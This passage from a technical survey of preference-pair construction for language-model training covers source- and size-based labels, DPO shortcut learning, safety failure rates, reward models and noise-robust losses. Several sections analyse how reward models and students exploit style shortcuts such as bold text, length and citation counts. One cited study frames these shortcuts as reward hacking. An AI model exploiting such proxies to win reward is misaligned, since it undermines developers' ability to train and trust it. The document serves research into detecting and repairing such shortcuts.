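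The amount of training also differed. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ often did serious damage with single-pair data, and they extended their search to much lower rates. They take this sensitivity as further evidence that single pairs change how training behaves. But they did not try the lower rates in some of their earlier runs, and at $10^{-8}$ a student hardly changes in 1,000 steps. Geng and colleagues used smaller batches, so even with their smallest dataset the student trained for about 3,000 steps at moderate rates. Some of Curci and colleagues' near-zero results may therefore reflect too little training.

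Picking the best of five random seeds raises a reported score, but it can't explain the parity with Tülu 3, whose developers did the same. The use of finished chat models can't explain the conflict either, because judged data improved all of them and the OLMo 2 student was not a finished model.

Neither team trained the small OLMo 2 on Geng and colleagues' Qwen 2.5 answers, which would separate the effect of the student from that of the answers. An even more useful experiment would change the suspected shortcut directly, for example by giving both answers in each pair the same formatting and repeating the training. Curci and colleagues considered this impractical for a large and varied dataset because the relevant features differ between subjects and nobody can list them in advance. Their results show that style can identify the source and that single pairs did worse in their set-up, but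 they don't establish that the first caused the second.

### Safety training with a stronger model's answers

A shortcut may do more harm when the developer wants to teach one specific behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each model with SFT on general and safety data, then with DPO on 10,000 prompts, and built the preference pairs in seven ways.

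Three of these methods use source labels. The rejected answer always comes from the student, and the chosen one comes from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or an existing dataset where it was the preferred answer. In another three, a reward model picks the best and worst of several answers written by the student alone, by all six students, or by 11 models including GPT-4o. The last method uses the existing dataset's own human-labeled pairs.

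The choice of method seemed to have little effect on general ability. With general-purpose prompts, each student's average over five tests varied by no more than two points between methods, though some individual test scores shifted more. One Mistral model scored 37% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, after training to prefer GPT-4o's answers over its own, compared with 47% after training on the original dataset. An 11-point gain on TruthfulQA offset that loss in the average.

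The researchers then repeated the training with safety prompts and gave each student 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5, and a score of 5 counted as a failure. The table shows the failure rates.

| Chosen over rejected | Average of six students | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's preferred answer over the student's | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model's answer over the student's | 55% | 33–69% |
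| GPT-4o's answer over the student's | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best over worst of six students' answers | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original pairs labeled by people | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best over worst of 11 models' answers | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best over worst of the student's own answers | 14% | 1–29% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own answers and that mixing in other models' answers is harmful. In the table, however, the labeling rule appears to matter more than the mixing. When a reward model chooses the winners, switching from the student's own answers to those of 11 models raises the failure rate by 8 points. Replacing the reward model's choice with the rule that GPT-4o's answer always wins raises it by another 32 points. That second change also alters which answers enter the pairs, so the labels may not account for the whole increase. Still, the three methods in which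 the source alone decides the label have the worst results.

This also resolves most of the apparent conflict with Curci and colleagues, who found that more models help. Their best dataset, like Wang and colleagues' pool of 11 models, combines varied answers with a judgment of each answer's quality.

The comparison doesn't show whether source labels made the students less safe than they were before DPO or merely failed to make them safer. Geng and colleagues did test safety before and after training. Tülu 3 resisted 90.1% of attempts to get around its safeguards after SFT, but only 74.7% after training on their best weak pairs, although it still refused plain harmful requests as often as before. The assumed ordering of the two sources was backwards for resistance to such attempts, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 that wrote the chosen answers scored 57.6%, against 71.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter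 version that wrote the rejected ones.

The reversed ordering can't be the only reason resistance fell. It also fell, to 82.0%, with a Llama pair in which the larger model is more resistant, and to 79.1% with Tülu 3's judged data. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts shared by all the datasets gave the students little to learn about safety.

### Labels that are too easy to predict

To look for the cause of the high failure rates, Wang and colleagues trained the student on two kinds of preference pairs. In one, GPT-4o's answer was labeled better than the student's own, and in the other, the best of the student's own answers was paired with the worst. The DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there with the GPT-4o pairs, but it remained fairly high and declined slowly with the student-only pairs.

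The DPO loss starts at about 0.69, and a value near zero means the student already scores the chosen answer far above the rejected one in almost every pair. Such pairs have very little further effect on training. If a difference in style is enough to produce this wide margin, the pairs provide almost no remaining training signal about safety.

Next, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's chosen answers from the student's rejected ones almost perfectly, but its scores overlapped when the pairs were the best and worst of the student's own answers. Across all the students and datasets, failure rates were high when the classifier's task was very easy or very hard, and lowest in between. The high rates in the very hard cases may be because the two answers hardly differed in safety.

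This pattern is only a correlation. The datasets that were easiest to separate were also the ones in which nobody had checked whether the chosen answer was safer, so their poor results could come from an easy shortcut or from labels that carry little information about safety.

Unlike Curci and colleagues, Wang and colleagues intervened on suspected shortcuts. With pairs that set the dataset's preferred answer against the student's, one model failed on 51% of the harmful requests. The failure rate was 49% when the chosen and rejected answers had the same average length, 60% when leftover markers and list symbols were removed from the text, and 53% when only pairs with equally relevant answers to the prompt were kept. With 100 requests per test, chance could explain all three changes. If the students relied on a shortcut, it was not one of these three features alone, and it remains unidentified.

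### Reward models that score other models' text

All the students above learned by DPO. A separate reward model, by contrast, usually scores text from a policy that wrote neither answer in the reward model's training pairs. The reward in the bold-text example scores a wrong answer in bold above a correct one in plain text. Suppose a third model uses bold in half of its answers, whether they are correct or not. If it gives one correct and one wrong answer to the same prompt, the reward scores the correct one higher 75% of the time, failing only when the wrong answer alone is in bold. If the third model never used bold, the reward would always score the correct answer higher.

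A shortcut feature therefore distorts the ranking only as much as it varies within the text the reward model scores. Reinforcement learning would soon put bold text in nearly every answer, and bold text would then no longer affect the ranking. But a feature without an upper limit, such as length or the number of headings, can keep distorting the ranking throughout training.

Findings about DPO may not apply directly to separate reward models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares the two in controlled experiments. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the scores implied by a language model became extremely inaccurate, while separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly. Separate reward models may depend less on particular words. This only slightly reduces the concern about source labels, because a paraphrase can keep the original's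 length and layout, and a reward model could still rely on those.

The most direct evidence comes from *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024). Sun and van der Schaar collected GPT-4's answers to prompts from the Anthropic-HH data and fine-tuned a small student model on them, using GPT-2 for harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness. They then trained reward models on three assumed orderings: GPT-4 over the student before fine-tuning, GPT-4 over the fine-tuned student, and the fine-tuned student over the student before fine-tuning. Each reward model picked the best of several answers by the fine-tuned student, and established reward models scored the picks.

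The reward model trained to score the fine-tuned student's answers above the original student's did best, even though its training data included none of GPT-4's better answers. Sun and van der Schaar had predicted this. GPT-4 differs from a small model in countless details, such as its choice of verbs, and a reward model can use any of them to identify the source. The fine-tuned and original students share most of these details, so they differ mainly in what the fine-tuning taught.

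The reward model trained to prefer GPT-4's answers over the original student's did worse, but it was the one scoring text from neither of its sources. The better model had cleaner labels, and it also had the advantage of scoring answers from the source it was trained to prefer. It also compared well with a reward model trained on human comparisons. When GPT-4 judged the answers the two models picked, the better model's picks won 42% of the comparisons on harmlessness and lost 23%, but on helpfulness they won 32% and lost 38%. Both students were small even for 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

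A reward model can have this problem and still be highly accurate on pairs like those in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write out their judgments, and reports that the more accurate of two kinds did not generally train better policies. The paper suggests that the more accurate kind's judgments became less reliable as the policy's text changed, but it did not test this explanation.

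Learning to recognize sources can sometimes be useful, however. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes reward models that first learn to tell many policies apart and to score text by its consistency with a target policy. This ability carried over to policies absent from their training, and the reward models improved several language models through reinforcement learning. Telling many sources apart requires attention to many features, whereas a single habit can be enough to separate two, so the model is more likely to learn some that concern quality.

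## Checking an assumed ordering and repairing the data

A developer can test an assumed ordering on a few hundred pairs before training on all of them. Judging a sample gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong, but the developer needs other tests to find out what a model would learn from the labels.

### Judging a random sample

The developer draws pairs at random, hides the sources, shuffles the order of the answers, and asks a person or a judge model to pick the better answer or declare a tie. Leaving out ties, the share of verdicts that match the labels estimates the labels' accuracy. With $n$ decided pairs and a true accuracy of $q$, the 95% margin of error is about

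$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

To measure an accuracy near 80% to within five percentage points, the developer needs $1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 / 0.05^2$, or about 246 decided pairs. Ties make the required sample larger. GPT-4 Turbo declared a tie in 31% of the pairs in Intel's dataset, and at that rate the developer has to sample about 360 pairs. At one to ten dollars per human comparison, that sample would cost 360 to 3,600 dollars. A program that checks final answers is cheaper, but it could decide only about a fifth of Sun and colleagues' pairs, so a sample of that kind would need about 1,230.

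Each type of task needs its own sample. Sun and colleagues' labels were far more accurate for search tasks than for reasoning questions, so an average over both would be wrong for each.

Errors can also depend on something other than the task. In the bold-text example, most of the wrong labels come from pairs with a correct plain answer and a wrong bold one. A random sample of 500 pairs would contain about 40 of these, enough to reveal the problem, but only if the developer thinks to sort the pairs by formatting. A judge who shares a bias with the ordering, such as a preference for long answers, will overestimate the labels' accuracy.

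### Predicting the labels from style

Even accurate labels can teach a shortcut if style predicts them. To check for this, the developer trains a small classifier only on style features, such as length, bold text and lists, and tests it on new pairs from each type of task. Accuracy near 50% means these features don't reveal the label. For comparison, style-only classifiers never exceeded 65% on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of whether reward models can follow an individual user's wishes, even after training on pairs of the same kind.

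Shuffling the data gives a better baseline than assuming 50%. *Style over Substance* (2026) used a classifier to predict preferences between descriptions of emotions from only the identities of the models that wrote them. The classifier scored 65.5, compared with 47.3 when the researchers shuffled the identities relative to the labels. When labels are assigned by source, the identities would predict them perfectly, so the classifier should be given only the features of the texts.

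If the classifier succeeds, the developer can test whether a particular feature is responsible by keeping only pairs in which that feature is equal. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) trained a classifier with four hand-coded features on text from Tülu 3, half of it written after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. On OLMo 2, the classifier favored the post-trained model's answer over the raw model's in 85.8% of 3,600 pairs. But among the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, it called 856 a tie. Nearly all of its preference came from counting citations, a shortcut that carried over from one model family to another.

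Filtering can create a shortcut too. For their search tasks, Sun and colleagues removed badly formatted answers from the chosen side only, so formatting errors appeared only in rejected answers. They did this to teach the correct format. But in early tests, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted output from 97% to 83%, and they switched to a method that also trains the model to imitate the chosen answers.

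High classifier accuracy doesn't prove that the labels are harmful, because a complete solution may be both longer and better. Labels can also be harmful when accuracy is low, since the classifier uses only features that the developer thought of.

### Changing the style but not the content

To find out whether a model actually relies on a shortcut, the developer can train a small trial reward model on the source labels and change the style of the answers it scores. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the chosen answer to keep its content while neutralizing its formatting, wordiness and stock phrases. It then compares the margin before and after:

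$$m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad m' = r(x,y_w') - r(x,y_l)$$

where $y_w'$ is the rewritten answer. A large change in the margin means that style contributes a lot to the score, and a negative $m'$ means that the preference has flipped.

In the bold-text example, removing the bold lowers any answer's score by 2.48 points. If a correct bold answer was chosen over a wrong plain one, the margin falls from 3.87 to 1.39 and the correct answer is still preferred. If a wrong bold answer was chosen over a correct plain one, the margin falls from 1.10 to −1.39, so the correct answer becomes the preferred one.

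People may prefer some formatting, so a reward model that scores it higher isn't always wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore also compares reward models with human judgment. A language model rewrites an answer to increase one feature, such as jargon, while keeping roughly the same length. The researchers then check whether the reward model gives the higher score to the version that most people prefer. Developers can also use a ready-made test, RM-Bench. *RightDiff* (2026) describes it as combining deliberate errors with superficial polish in 1,327 queries about chat, mathematics, programming and safety, so a reward model does well only if it ranks substance above style.

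All these tests depend on careful rewriting, because a language model told to change only the tone may also drop a fact or correct a mistake.

### Training on reversed labels

Another test, which takes more compute, is to train a small student twice on the same pairs, once with the assigned labels and once with the labels reversed. In Geng and colleagues' test, the student trained on the assigned labels scored 1.1 points higher. This suggests that the direction mattered, but confirming such a small gap takes several training runs. If both versions improve the student, as in one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the gain may come from something other than the ordering, such as the choice of checkpoint.

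This test can't show why the direction matters. If the chosen answers are longer and the benchmark's judge favors long answers, the assigned labels will produce higher scores whether or not they reflect quality.

### Combining size labels with judged pairs

When an assumed ordering is only partly reliable, developers can filter the pairs, as they did for ALMoST, or add judged ones. Olmo 3 Instruct's developers added judged pairs. They first updated the judged data behind OLMo 2 by replacing the GPT-4o judge with GPT-4.1 and having newer models write the answers, but the result was no better than the old data. They suspect that nearly all the new answers were good, leaving little contrast between the chosen and rejected ones. They then made sure that the pool for every prompt included answers from weak models, and used the worst-scoring answer as the rejected one.

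Separately, they built preference pairs by model size from the same two Qwen3 models used for Olmo 3 Think, but without written reasoning. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter development model's scores on nine benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks.

| Preference data | All nine | BIG-Bench Hard | Other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| OLMo 2's judged data | 55.5 | 55.6 | 55.5 |
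| Updated judge and writers | 55.4 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| The same, with weak models in every pool | 56.3 | 50.4 | 57.1 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| Size labels only | 57.6 | 49.5 | 58.6 |
| Size labels and judged pairs | 60.4 | 66.9 | 59.5 |

The size rule alone matched the improved judged pairs overall. It did better in mathematics (79.1 against 72.6 on MATH) but worse at following precise instructions (78.6 against 82.3 on IFEval). *Olmo 3* concludes that the two kinds of data complement each other, but most of the combination's lead comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where it scored 13 points more than either kind of new data alone. On the other eight benchmarks, it led the size rule by only about one point.

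Both kinds of data also favored long answers. The chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the size-based pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This removes the extreme cases, but the chosen answer can still be slightly longer in most of the remaining pairs.

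The limit made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its scores on mathematics benchmarks. The developers accepted this because they almost always preferred the shorter answers when they read them. The model trained with the limit also performed better after reinforcement learning. The developers suggest that short answers make better use of the 8,000 tokens the 7-billion-parameter model could write per answer during that stage.

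They also tuned the amount of preference data. With size labels, scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test stopped rising at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and more data sometimes lowered them.

### Pairs that share a generator or most of their text

Pooling many generators makes a source harder to recognize. A developer can also have one model write both answers, so that its habits appear in both. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to train a judge. The Mixtral model answered a question, then altered the question slightly and wrote a good answer to the altered version, which became the rejected answer to the original question. Both answers are competent, so the judge has to check which one fits the question.

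The judge, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, compared the answers in each pair 15 times and explained its reasoning. The researchers kept one comparison that agreed with the label, or dropped the pair if none did, then fine-tuned Llama on the results and repeated the process. After five rounds, its accuracy on RewardBench, a test for judges and reward models, had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%, compared with 87.0% for training on human preferences. On MT-Bench, the judge's agreement with people rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Asking Mixtral directly for a bad answer gave 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% for having it answer an altered question.

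The method assumes that an answer to the altered question is a worse answer to the original. This assumption is false if the alteration is trivial. Style may still reveal which answer is labeled worse, because Mixtral wrote the two answers under different prompts.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo improve answers from a student model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, through small changes that left most of the text the same. They always labeled the revision as the chosen answer. For comparison, they had GPT-4 Turbo write answers from scratch and always preferred those to the student's. They trained the student with DPO and with APO-zero, a loss that explicitly raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. The table shows the change in score on two versions of MixEval-Hard,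 a set of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints.

| Chosen over rejected | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, June version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over the student's answer | −1.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the student's | −6.9 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −12.0 |
| Better over worse of two student answers, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

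SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's own answers raised the student's scores, so the answers weren't bad. Labeling them as better than the student's answers did harm, probably because the two differed in many irrelevant ways. The revisions avoided most of this harm, but with ordinary DPO they worked no better than judged pairs.

Treating revisions as the preferred answers assumes that every edit is an improvement. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three but also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. Training the student on the revisions with DPO made its answers 966 characters longer on average, so it may still have learned from differences in length rather than quality.

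A developer can also damage the rejected answer instead of improving the chosen one. *Learning from One Another* introduces Delta Preference Transfer, which takes both answers from one generator and inserts a controlled local failure into the rejected one. It improved mathematical reasoning without a judge or any ranking of models. The method still assumes that the damaged answer is worse, which is usually safe, but the training data contains only the kinds of failure that the developer knows how to insert.

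*VisualDeltas* (2026) instead degrades the input. A 7-billion-parameter model answers the same question about an image at high and low resolution, and the high-resolution answer is labeled as preferred. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on questions about tables from 66.4% to 67.2%, about the same as preferring a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to a 3-billion-parameter model's. Resolution alone was a weak guide to which answer was better, since accuracy rose to 69.9% when the researchers used only pairs in which the high-resolution answer was correct and the other was wrong.

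### Losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer who can't correct the labels can change the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label flips with the same known probability $\varepsilon$, below one half. If $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss for a pair as labeled and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ the loss with the labels swapped, their corrected loss is

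$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

A label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. When the loss is averaged over both cases, the terms for the wrong order cancel. The term for the true order has the weight $\big((1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big)/(1-2\varepsilon) = 1$, so the average equals the loss on error-free labels. The correction requires roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data, which is 2.8 times as much with 20% of labels flipped and 25 times as much with 40%.

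The correction works well on randomly flipped labels, the errors it was designed for. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with 40% of the preference labels flipped at random. The model trained with the corrected loss reached a reward of 0.99, the same as with clean labels, while the one trained with ordinary DPO reached 0.88.

With source labels, the same correction can make the problem worse. In effect, it replaces the observed frequency $P$ of a label with $(P-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. A developer who finds 20% of the labels wrong in the bold-text example might set $\varepsilon = 0.2$. When a wrong bold answer is paired with a correct plain one, the label favors the wrong answer 75% of the time, and the correction raises this to 92%. When a correct bold answer is paired with a wrong plain one, the label favors the correct answer 98%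 of the time, and the correction raises this to 130%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate error rate $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair. If $p$ is the model's probability that the label is right, their loss is

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\big]$$

A small classifier predicts the label error rate $\varepsilon_x$ from the answers' lengths, their probabilities and the student's implied scores. If the predicted rate is above one half, training pushes towards the rejected answer. In principle this could repair the bold-text example, where the rate should be 75% for wrong bold answers chosen over correct plain ones. But the log density ratio already explains the source labels perfectly with an error rate of zero, so the data provides little evidence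 for such a high rate. The developer would need some pairs with trusted labels.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each pair as correctly labeled, flipped or tied. Allowing ties should suit source labels better, since so many of their pairs have no clear winner. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method's average win rate against ordinary DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. However, it uses the student's own implied scores to classify pairs, so it may treat wrong labels as correct if the student has learned a shortcut.

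### Source identity as a measure of similarity

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* avoids ranking the sources during its first stage of training. Its method, POLAR (policy discriminative learning), trains a reward model to recognize whether two texts come from the same model. For each piece of text $x$, the researchers pick two models from a pool of 184, including checkpoints. One writes two continuations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the other writes one, $b$. With $a_1$ as the reference, the loss is

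$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

Any model's response can be on either side of a preference pair. Bold text therefore scores high when the reference uses bold and low when the reference is plain, so the reward model isn't trained to favor bold text regardless of the reference.

This stage provides no information about quality. After it, the 1.8-billion-parameter version used a good reference answer to predict which of two other answers people preferred. It was right 66.3% of the time, barely better than a standard measure of text similarity at 65.5%. The researchers then had annotators rank three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer became the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second above the third. Its accuracy rose to 74.0%.

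For reinforcement learning, the researchers took reference answers from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and rewarded the policy for giving similar answers. This brings back an assumption about sources, because a strong model's answer is the target even when it is wrong. The next table shows the average scores of InternLM3, an 8-billion-parameter policy, across 20 benchmarks. The reward models in the table have 7 billion parameters.

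| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| SFT on the reference answers | 56.4 |
| Reward model trained on the human rankings, without references | 59.7 |
| The same, with references | 60.8 |
| POLAR, which first learns to recognize sources | 63.2 |

Learning to recognize sources thus accounts for a little over a third of POLAR's gain.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* also gives an example that shows how much the score still depends on style. The question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference answer gives only the correct number, three. A short correct answer with different wording scored −1.3, and a short wrong one scored −9.9. A correct answer that first spelled out the word scored −6.5, about five points lower than the short correct answer because of its style, but still higher than every wrong answer. The method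 is also expensive. Training the 7-billion-parameter version to recognize sources took 175 hours on 912 GPUs, which removes the main reason for using source labels unless many projects share the resulting reward model.
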